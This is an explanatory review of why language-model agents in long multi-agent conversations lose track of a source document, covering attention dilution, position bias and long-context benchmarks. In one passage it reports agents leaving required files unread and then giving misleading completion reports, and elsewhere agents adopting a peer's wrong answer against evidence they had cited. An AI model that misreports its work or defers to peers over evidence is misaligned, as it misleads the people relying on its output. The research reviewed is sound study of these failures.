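# Why language models lose track of the original artifact in long multi-agent conversations

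## The parts of a multi-agent conversation and the ways an artifact can be lost

In a multi-agent conversation, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on a task by writing messages to one another. Developers use these conversations to review documents, write code and debate hard problems, usually in the hope that one participant will catch another's mistakes. The task nearly always starts from an artifact, which is something fixed such as a document, an image, a codebase or a problem statement. As messages pile up, the participants can base their answers increasingly on what they have written about the artifact and less on the artifact itself.

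In an invented but ordinary case, three agents review a supply contract, and all three have the full text in context throughout. Clause 14 lets the buyer terminate on 90 days' notice, but only after the first year. The first agent writes that the buyer may terminate on 90 days' notice at any time. The second agent, which is pricing the deal, uses that sentence to calculate the exit cost. The third compiles the final report, where the client reads that it can leave at any time.

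Real exchanges go wrong in much the same way. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked deepseek-v3.2 whether the director Wayne Wang or the director W. D. Richter is from the US. According to the passages in its prompt, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. The model answered Richter when it worked alone. When it also received a message from another agent that favoured Wang, it went through both birthplaces, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, and then answered Wang "for consistency".

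### What each agent reads

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is all the text and images it receives for one answer, and its length is measured in tokens. An agent is a language model that runs with its own prompt and role and exchanges messages with other agents. In one round, each agent may send one message. The transcript is the accumulated messages an agent has to read, and a peer message is any message in it from another agent.

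A model retains nothing between answers except what the surrounding software puts back into its context, so the software has to build every prompt afresh. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) calls this step context assembly. It determines what goes into the prompt, in what order, with what priority and with what degree of trust. These choices strongly affect whether the model keeps track of the artifact.

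One option is to show every agent everything. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, formalize this by making an agent's output at step *t* a function of its current query and every earlier output by every agent with a path to it in the communication network. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple version, a group chat that opens with the user's task. Each agent reads the whole chat, does its part and appends a summary, so the context grows linearly with the number of steps.

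Debate systems often keep only the last round of responses. In the experiments in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), each of three agents receives the question every round, along with its own and the other two agents' responses from the previous round, but nothing from older rounds.

In the third arrangement, an agent receives only a message handed over by another agent. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, built such a chain. The first agent reads a task brief and restates it, and every later agent reads and restates only the previous agent's version. Many working systems mix these arrangements. The second agent in the Gong experiments gets another agent's draft and its own copy of the evidence, and *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes agents that leave notes in a shared memory for others to look up.

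### How a growing transcript dilutes attention

Nearly all current language models use attention to draw on earlier text when predicting the next token. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) describes the standard form. The current position has a query vector, and each position up to and including it has a key vector and a value vector. The model takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The model does this in every layer, in many parallel units called heads.

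Long transcripts are a worry because softmax attention weights sum to one, so the weight given to tokens in each new message reduces the total left for earlier tokens.

Suppose an artifact has *A* tokens, the transcript has *T* tokens, and artifact tokens have an average score advantage of *g*. The artifact's attention share, meaning the fraction of the weight that falls on it, is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{A\,e^{g}}{A\,e^{g} + T}$$

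(Strictly, $e^{g}$ is the ratio of the two groups' average exponentiated scores. Read that way, the formula is exact for a context that holds nothing else.)

If the contract is 4,000 tokens long and each of the three agents writes 500 tokens a round, *T* grows by 1,500 per round. At *g* = 0, a token of discussion receives as much attention as a token of contract, so the contract's share is 73% after one round, 57% after two, 40% after four and 25% after eight. Keeping the share at 50% after eight rounds requires each contract token to receive three times the weight of a transcript token, or a *g* of ln 3, about 1.1. Keeping it at the first-round level of 73% requires a *g* of about 2.1. Each doubling of the transcript adds 0.69 to the *g* needed to hold any given share.

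These figures assume that each agent sees the full transcript. If the software shows only the last round, *T* stays at 1,500 and the share at 73%, however long the debate runs. If each agent passes only a message to the next, the share is zero from the second agent on.

The overall share may also be the wrong measure, because the third agent needs only clause 14, perhaps 60 of the contract's 4,000 tokens. For a head to put half its weight there, the clause needs a score advantage of about 4.2 over everything else when the contract stands alone, and about 5.6 after eight rounds. On this arithmetic, a model that can pick the clause out of the bare contract already has most of the score advantage it needs to pick it out after the discussion.

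Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, proved the *g* = 0 case for prefixes, which are short stretches of text or learned vectors that steer the tone or topic of a model's writing. If scores have the same distribution at every position, the prefix's expected share of attention is its length divided by the total length. They also showed that the share still shrinks in inverse proportion to total length under a much weaker condition, that the prefix's advantage stays below some fixed bound. Curves of that shape closely fitted the attention they measured, though their generated texts ran to at most 512 tokens, about one agent's message in the example. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that a single relevant token among *N* needs an advantage that grows like log *N* to keep the same attention weight. For longer inputs, *LongGuard* (2026) reports the expected decline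 in six safety classifiers, and a recovery when the relevant passage recurs throughout the text.

This is a toy model that treats all heads and layers as one average, and real heads are far from average. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models, although it carries almost no information. The formula leaves out these "attention sinks". It also doesn't cover models that rely only partly on softmax attention. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Batra and colleagues tested, 24 of the 32 layers carry earlier text forward in a running state, with no softmax over past tokens.

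### Attention weight is not influence

A token with a large attention weight may still have little effect on the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that, in the language models of the time, attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different sets of weights could produce the same prediction.

This follows from the attention equation, in which a token's contribution to the output depends on its weight, the length of its value vector and whether that vector points the same way as the rest of the sum. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiply the three together, and in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the product predicted the damage from deleting tokens better than raw weights did. Attention and contribution can also differ very widely for images. In most of the vision models in *Attention Sinks in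 VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), sink tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image and supplied 3% to 16% of the output's magnitude. But in Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, the sinks supplied most of the output, so no fixed discount on their attention weights would work for every model.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence more directly, by whether removing a passage substantially changes what the model generates. Attention weights averaged over all heads predict this effect unreliably. With a separate learned coefficient for each head, however, the weights predicted it about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every answer. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, and a falling average share of attention is a reason to run the removal test,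 though it can't replace the test's result.

### Absent, poorly used, or overruled

The misstatement about clause 14 could have reached the client by three routes, and they call for different repairs.

The artifact may be absent from the context, as it would have been in the contract case if the third agent had received only its colleagues' notes. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which a handoff summary keeps a fact but drops the phrase that limited its use, such as "for the scheduler only", so the next agent can't know that a limit existed. "Only after the first year" is the kind of phrase that gets dropped. An artifact can also be absent because an agent never opened it, even if the file was in a shared folder. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs,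 and for every model most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

The artifact can also be present but poorly used. In this case, the third agent has clause 14 in its prompt but would misread or overlook it even if no other agent had written about it. This category includes dilution, position bias (the tendency to use information better or worse depending only on where it appears in the context), and plain misreading, which most likely explains the first agent's original mistake.

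Finally, an agent may use the artifact but defer to its peers' claims when they conflict with it. The agent can read the clause correctly, and perhaps does, but still gives its colleague's version. The Wang and Richter exchange is a clear example.

Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a single agent whose context grows by a fixed number of tokens at each step, and compare it with a series of fresh agents that each start from the task statement and a short summary. The single agent becomes less accurate as its context lengthens. The fresh agents avoid that problem but lose whatever the summaries leave out. In an illustration with numbers chosen for plausibility, an agent reconciles a ledger that adds 400 tokens per transaction, and its chance of error on one step rises from about 1% to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19%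 by the 100th. They then measured both effects on a real ledger task with one model and predicted that splitting the work would start to help at about 10 steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. In those tests, the reduction in poor use outweighed the harm from the little that was absent from the summaries, but a worse summary could reverse that result.

### Which study designs can tell them apart

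Readers cannot tell from the final report alone which of the three routes occurred, because all three end in the same sentence. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which simulates enterprise workflows, counts a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents interacted and how that interaction contributed to the failure.

Reading the transcript reveals more, but often doesn't show whether the problem was poor use or overruling. In one case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), the team agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Its radiology agent endorsed the group's synthesis and repeated the synthesis's comparison of patient subgroups, adding only generic remarks about good practice. That message doesn't show whether the agent misread the study or deferred to the group. *BLADE* (2026) offers finer labels for how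 one step uses another's information, including faithful use, misinterpretation and "unverified adoption", where an agent treats a colleague's guess as fact. These labels describe what appears in the transcript, but they don't establish what the agent would have answered without the colleague's message.

That requires running the agent again with parts of its context missing. Gong and colleagues did so with a two-by-two design that varied whether the receiving agent had the evidence and whether it saw a peer message. The scores below are for gpt-4o-mini, an old, small model, on three sets of questions that require combining passages and one set of database queries (BIRD).

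| Benchmark | Neither | Evidence only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| LBMusique | 14.6 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| BIRD | 4.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 40.0 |

On the three question sets, seeing the evidence raised the agent's score by 27 to 40 points when it had no message, and by less than 2 points when it had one. The agent seems to stop using the artifact once it has a message, but part of the drop is harmless redundancy, because a good message already contains what the agent would have found in the passages.

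To get around the redundancy, Gong and colleagues looked at single questions. They kept those that an agent answered correctly from the evidence in at least two of three solo runs, which rules out absence and makes inability to use the evidence unlikely. Then they added the peer's message. Across five receiving models, including kimi-k2.6 and glm-5, 297 of 2,667 such answers (11.1%) turned wrong, with a high of 32% for kimi-k2.6 on BIRD. In 77 of 82 audited flips, the agent had adopted the peer's wrong answer. An agent distracted by extra text would have made more varied errors, so overruling is the better explanation. The traces of deepseek-v3.2 and kimi-k2.6 support it, because in nearly all the flipped cases these models cited the relevant evidence before following the peer. The other two models whose traces were examined, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4, mostly wrote no reasoning, so their traces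 provide little evidence either way.

Conversations with several rounds need further comparisons because agents can change their answers on a second look, even without peer messages. Batra and colleagues therefore run a reflection control, in which agents get the same number of rounds but see no peer messages. They also replace peer messages with neutral filler of the same length, which keeps the dilution but removes the claims. If the filler does as much harm as the real messages, the cause is their length, and if it does no harm, the cause is their content. A third intervention blocks later tokens from attending to the peers' text to test whether peers influence answers through attention, but in Qwen3.5-9B the block cannot be applied to the 24 layers that carry a running state.

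In a relay such as Zeng's, no agent after the first can consult the brief, so the design isolates absence but cannot test the other two ways of losing an artifact. Neither the Gong nor the Batra design tests a case like the contract, in which agents discuss a long document for eight rounds. Gong's design tests a single handoff, and Batra's uses questions with fixed options or numeric answers.

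## Theory and tests of how one model reads a long input

Poor use of an artifact doesn't depend on peer messages, so researchers can study it with one model and a long prompt, which is much easier to control than a debate. They have varied where the needed information appears, how much other text the prompt contains and what that text is about. Theorists have tried to derive the effect of position from the models' architecture.

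### Why the start and end of a context have more influence

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces position bias to three parts of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The paper treats each layer as a step that moves influence between positions. Multiplying the steps together gives each input token's share of influence on the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

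The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This favors the start of the context, because content from early tokens can reach the last token by more routes. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the last token draws 25% of its content from each of the four. The second and third tokens now also contain content from the first, while the first contains only its own. After a second layer, the four tokens' shares of the last token's content are therefore 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, in order of position. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that in a model with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

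Trained models don't collapse in this way, and the theory credits their residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so that each position keeps part of its earlier content. Herasimchyk and colleagues write the step at layer *t* as

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ holds the flows that attention produces, $I$ leaves every position as it was, and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of attention in that layer. With $\lambda = 1/2$ in both layers, the shares in the four-token example become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The first and last tokens now have the most influence, although the example involves no language and no training. (In an infinitely deep model a constant $\lambda$, however small, would still end in collapse. Later tokens keep some influence only if the $\lambda$ values add up to a finite total.)

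Position encoding gives attention information about word order, and it can increase the weight on recent text. ALiBi subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the attention score between positions *i* and *j*, so a token's score falls in proportion to its distance. At an illustrative *m* of 0.001, a clause 4,000 tokens back loses 4 points, nearly all of the 4.2-point advantage that clause 14 needed when the contract was the only input. RoPE, which the Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. In the theory, any encoding that shifts attention toward recent tokens also shifts the end result toward them.

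To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for every layer of ten open models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They then compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence, which is how strongly the probability of the model's next token responded to small changes in the input token at that position. They calculated the error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the prediction into the measurement, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with $\lambda$ estimated for each layer. For the ALiBi models, the prediction did not use the content of the text.

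That is a close fit for such a simple model. But the main tests used prompts of 256 tokens, about half of one agent's message in the contract example, and they measured average influence rather than success at a task. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task success for later work.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window over eight texts and measured how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer of four older models, the largest of them Llama-3-8B. The profiles hardly changed when they scrambled the words, which supports an origin in the model and not in the text. The preference for recent positions grew steadily with depth, while the slight preference for the start faded after the early layers. This is compatible with the previous result, despite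 the apparent disagreement, because Rahimi and colleagues measured the internal states at each layer, and by the late layers the states at recent positions already contain whatever earlier layers collected from the beginning.

Training also matters because it sets the $\lambda$ values that the theory takes as given. Instruction-tuning examples usually open with the instructions, which might teach a model to favor the start. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lost in the Middle* by comparing MPT-30B before and after instruction tuning. Both versions did best with the needed document at the start or end of the prompt, and tuning shrank the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. Instruction tuning therefore probably doesn't create the bias. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version favored only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion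 versions favored both ends. Liu, Lin and colleagues suspect that models learn to use the start from web text such as question-and-answer pages, but they didn't test that.

### Moving the answer through the prompt

The main experiment in *Lost in the Middle* gave the effect its name. Liu, Lin and colleagues gave each model 2,655 real search queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search system had ranked the other passages as relevant. The researchers then varied only the position of the passage containing the answer.

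With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages, which is higher than its score with the right passage in tenth place. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied much less with position, from 55.9% to 60.1%. Replacing the wrong passages, which were search results, with random Wikipedia passages raised every model's accuracy, but position still mattered.

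These models date from 2023 and their scores are out of date, but a follow-up test in the same paper still bears on how developers order a prompt. Because of the causal mask, a model cannot use a question that comes after the documents while it processes them. Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the data. On a lookup task with 300 pairs of random identifiers, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) from 45.6% at its worst position to a perfect score. Scores on the Wikipedia questions changed little. An agent that reads a contract before a dispute about clause 14 is in the same situation, because it has already processed the clause when it reaches the dispute and can only look back at it.

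### Position and filler in the 2026 tests

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the question itself, placing a school-level math word problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. They filled the rest of the prompt with other math problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. Prompts were 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, with 50 problems per condition. They tested five models and then four newer releases from the same makers.

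The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when the problem moved from the end to the middle at the longest setting. The last four rows are the newer releases, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test with unrelated prose.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
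| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | |

Accuracy depended heavily on the filler's subject. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 49 or 50 of the 50 problems in either position when the surrounding text was prose, but only 4 of 50 in the middle when it was other problems with solutions. Only Qwen 2.5-7B, the smallest and oldest model in the set, clearly lost accuracy in unrelated prose.

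The newer releases mostly fixed the loss among worked solutions but not the loss among unanswered problems, where only the MiMo model clearly improved on its predecessor. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the small differences between generations mean little. Longer prompts increased the loss for some models but not others. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points among worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss among unanswered problems was largest in the shortest prompts. On multiple-choice science questions at 8,000 tokens, all nine models did worse in the middle of the prompt, though only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

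As a control, Zhang, Huang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal score with the problem at the end. Putting both copies in the middle was less reliable. Kimi k2.5's score rose from 40% to 92%, but Qwen's stayed at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, adding the copy at the end fully restored the scores of two of the four models they checked and left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

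The models could therefore solve the problems with all that filler present, but they may not have failed to *read* the problem in the middle. In the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers from the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. For Qwen at 8,000 tokens among worked solutions, every wrong answer matched the answer to the last filler problem in the prompt. A model that answers the wrong problem has lost track of which one it was assigned. A second copy at the end shows which problem to answer and also makes the text easier to reach. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the copy changes several things at once, and that interference from the other questions may be a better description than sensitivity to position.

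This reading is at least as worrying for multi-agent transcripts. Agents often raise side questions, and an agent that takes up the latest one has dropped the original task, even if it could recite the artifact perfectly.

### Separating length, distance and distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that can find the evidence still does worse when the prompt is long. They put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between them. The models had to add three variables from a list of 50, solve math word problems (GSM8K), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and write short programs (HumanEval).

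In a separate run to check retrieval, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B passed this check on 97% of the exam questions, both with the short prompts and with 30,000 extra tokens. Its accuracy in answering the same questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the extra tokens.

The paper's headline range of losses, 13.9% to 85%, is in percentage points. The upper end is Llama's drop from 96% to 11% on the addition task. The range leaves out at least one smaller loss, Llama's 12.3 points on GSM8K at full length. The phrase "perfect retrieval" also overstates the results in some conditions, since Mistral-7B's recitation score on the exam questions fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens. And because recitation was tested in a separate run, it shows that a model can copy the evidence on request, but not that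 it used the evidence when it solved the problem.

Du and colleagues then tried to rule out the other explanations. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later masked the extra tokens so that the model could not attend to them. In another version, they moved the evidence to just before the question and put the spaces in front of both. The table shows Llama's losses with 30,000 extra tokens.

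| Extra tokens | Addition | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Spaces before both | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |

The masked version is the most informative about dilution because masked tokens take no share of attention. The formula in the previous section therefore predicts no loss, yet Llama lost 20 to 50 points. The distance between the evidence and the question must itself lower the score. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work that attributes the effect to training, where some positions and distances occur more often than others.

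In the last row the distance is gone, but the model can still attend to the spaces. Llama's loss on addition was less than half what it was with the spaces in between, while its loss on the exam questions hardly changed. No version removed both the distance and the attention to extra tokens, so "length alone" covers at least two possible causes. How much each contributes seems to depend on the task.

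The large, consistent losses were in two small open models that were already old in 2025, and it is unclear how much of this carries over to stronger models. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 with spaces between evidence and question, though without the recitation check. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. The only very large drop among these three was Claude's on the exam questions, from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude may have stopped giving its answer in the expected form.

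Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that makes a search database for AI applications, reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Performance became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The tests kept the question and the relevant sentence fixed and added irrelevant text around them. According to the blogger jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, accuracy fell faster when the relevant sentence had little wording or meaning in common with the question, and when the added text contained plausible wrong candidates. Chroma's results point in the same direction as those of Du and colleagues, but they can't confirm that length does harm by itself, because adding plausible wrong candidates tests distraction as well as length.

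### When the long input is a discussion

Most long-context tests use essays, encyclopedia passages or random strings. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and a Reddit debate forum, with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Human contributors wrote 1,462 multiple-choice questions about them. To answer one question about a debate on middle-class alienation, a model must find where the debate's longest chain of replies first turns from class and privilege to how companies distribute wages. Searching for words like "class" and "wages" doesn't help, because they occur all over the thread.

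Across 18 models, the average score was 43.9% with the full discussion in context. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 63.0%, when instructed to eliminate wrong options first. Human readers averaged 72.4%. Models that received the question without the discussion scored 38.0%, so tens of thousands of tokens of evidence added only about 6 points on average. Shuffling the comments lowered scores by 3.5 points, so their order helped the models only a little.

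Length had almost nothing to do with it. The correlation between a thread's length and accuracy was only −0.18. Giving the models just the relevant part of the thread, as the question's author had marked it, raised the average to 55.0%. That leaves most of the errors in place, and a further test on 510 questions with Claude Opus 4.7 shows where they come from:

| What Claude Opus 4.7 received | Accuracy |
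|---|---|
| Full discussion, with step-by-step reasoning | 63.1% |
| The relevant part marked | 66.7% |
| Each comment correctly labeled under the question's criterion | 81.4% |
| Both | 98.6% |

The model mainly had trouble classifying comments, for example telling whether a reply was an objection or a clarification. An agent needs the same skill to tell whether its colleagues have settled a point or merely stopped discussing it.

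The benchmark resembles a multi-agent transcript more than any collection of essays does, but the model reads the conversation without taking part in it. It has to report what people said and how they responded to one another, but it doesn't have to decide whether they were right, and it has no separate document to check them against.

### Recent frontier models

The newest models handle far longer inputs than those discussed above. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, gives a model a long list of connections in a network and asks it to trace paths through them, which requires more than finding one passage. According to the developer site Agentpedia, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the path-tracing questions at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the older Opus 4.8. On simpler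 questions about which points connect directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. These results are from June. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as more capable in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving.

Performance still declines with length, but the decline now begins far beyond the 16,000 tokens that the contract and eight rounds of discussion take up. Results broken down by position are harder to find. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the official documents for the four newer releases they tested and found none of seven well-known families of long-context tests in the main results tables, which mostly listed coding and agent benchmarks.

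Other tests show that factors besides length can make a long input hard. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a run of five in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each a run of the same length with one pair of words swapped. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but accuracy generally dropped sharply as the variants became harder, with some exceptions. For example, asking for *all* matching runs, when there was still only one, hurt most models but helped Opus. The decoys resemble the nearly correct paraphrases common in agents' messages, such as the first agent's version of clause 14.

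Models also find text by its content much more easily than by its position. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter in a list of four 27% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B picked the right item in lists of twenty 83.9% of the time when counting from the start, but only 16.1% when counting from the end. Reasoning helped larger models a lot, raising Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy from 63% to 94%. An instruction to answer the objection two messages back depends on finding text by position, while an instruction to check clause 14 mostly doesn't.

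### What carries over to a transcript

An agent's prompt often has the artifact first and the discussion after it, but the start's advantage in the U-shaped curve was narrow. In the test with 20 passages of about 150 tokens each, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 75.8% when the answer was in the first passage to 57.2% when it was in the fifth. On that pattern, the contract's title and opening lines would benefit, but clause 14 probably wouldn't. The latest peer messages are near the end of the prompt, where accuracy was also higher. Newer models may have a flatter curve, at least in neutral text.

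Unlike neutral text, a transcript is about the same subject as the artifact, and filler on the same subject did more harm in the tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues. Some of the transcript also repeats the artifact, which can help. If an agent quotes clause 14 correctly in the last round, the quotation works much like the second copy of the math problem at the end of the prompt. If the agent drops the condition about the first year, a slightly wrong version of the clause is in that favorable position instead. Whether more discussion makes an agent better or worse at using the artifact therefore depends on what the discussion repeats and how accurately, so single-model tests don't give a general answer.

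These experiments also don't test persuasion. The worked solutions in the filler were correct answers to other problems, and the extra passages in *Lost in the Middle* did not contain the answer. No text in these experiments argued for a wrong answer to the question the model had to solve, as the first agent's message about termination does. A model could pass all of these tests and still defer to another agent that confidently argues for a wrong answer.

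The tests give an estimate of how much trouble to expect without messages from other agents. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested five models on short, self-contained math problems, each placed in 32,000 tokens of unrelated prose, twice the length of the contract and its eight rounds. For four of the models, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed the score by no more than 2 points. Finding the right clause in a contract is harder, but these results suggest that a model of similar quality would lose little accuracy in a control run like that of Batra and colleagues, where neutral filler replaces peer messages.

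## Experiments that add turns to a conversation or rounds to a debate

An agent in a conversation reads its own earlier answers as well as the artifact and its peers' messages. Two kinds of experiment include these earlier answers, which long-prompt tests leave out. Some researchers give a single model its task piece by piece, and others have several agents discuss the same question round after round. Scores fall in both settings, but a lower score doesn't always mean the model lost track of the artifact.

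### One instruction spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that each carry one piece of information. For example, a school math problem becomes five short messages. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later ones add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. The conversation ends when the tested model gets the answer right or the shards run out.

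The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and software commands, solving math problems, captioning tables and summarizing sets of about twenty documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the sharded conversation, and a single message listing all the shards as bullet points. On average the bulleted version kept 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording did little harm. The conversations kept about 61%, which is the 39% drop the paper reports. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. If anything, the comparison favors the conversations, because a model could try again at each turn and needed only one correct attempt.

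Laban and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on one instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average score over ten instructions drops from 90% to 60%. If it now always solves six of them and always fails the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its average unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and always fails the tenth, both averages are 90. The measured results were closer to the second case, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%.

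So the models could still solve most of the tasks, but less often. However, on a task with a right answer, the aptitude measure gives a model a score of 100 if it succeeds in two of ten runs, so its success rate could fall from 100% to 20% without any recorded loss of aptitude.

The number of turns hardly mattered. When Laban and colleagues cut 31 instructions into anything from two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became unreliable at two. And in a translation task, where each message simply added two sentences to translate, neither model got worse. The trouble seems to start when a later message changes an answer that the model has already given. Models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then kept building on them. In the code and math conversations, they averaged 30.9% when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4%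 when it came in the last fifth. (The models chose when to answer, so this is only a correlation.)

In a variation especially relevant to agents, the user repeated every shard in one final message after the sharded conversation. This put the whole task at the end of the prompt, where models usually use information best. The recap helped, but the earlier conversation still lowered scores. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the recap, up from 59.1% without it but 14 points below the 90.9% it scored on the bulleted list alone. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% with the recap, 50.4% without it and 84.4% on the list alone.

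### Ambiguity, habit and late information

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame on the requests. They write the probability of a response *R*, given the context *C*, as a sum over the intentions *I* that the user might have:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request. The second is its ability to work out what the user wants, and they think only this one suffers. A model that lacks details guesses what an average user would want, and a larger model only makes the same guess more confidently. The simulated user doesn't object to wrong guesses but moves on to the next fact, which a model could reasonably take as acceptance. They propose a "mediator" model that rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction for the assistant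 to answer, and they report that it recovered much of the loss across models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

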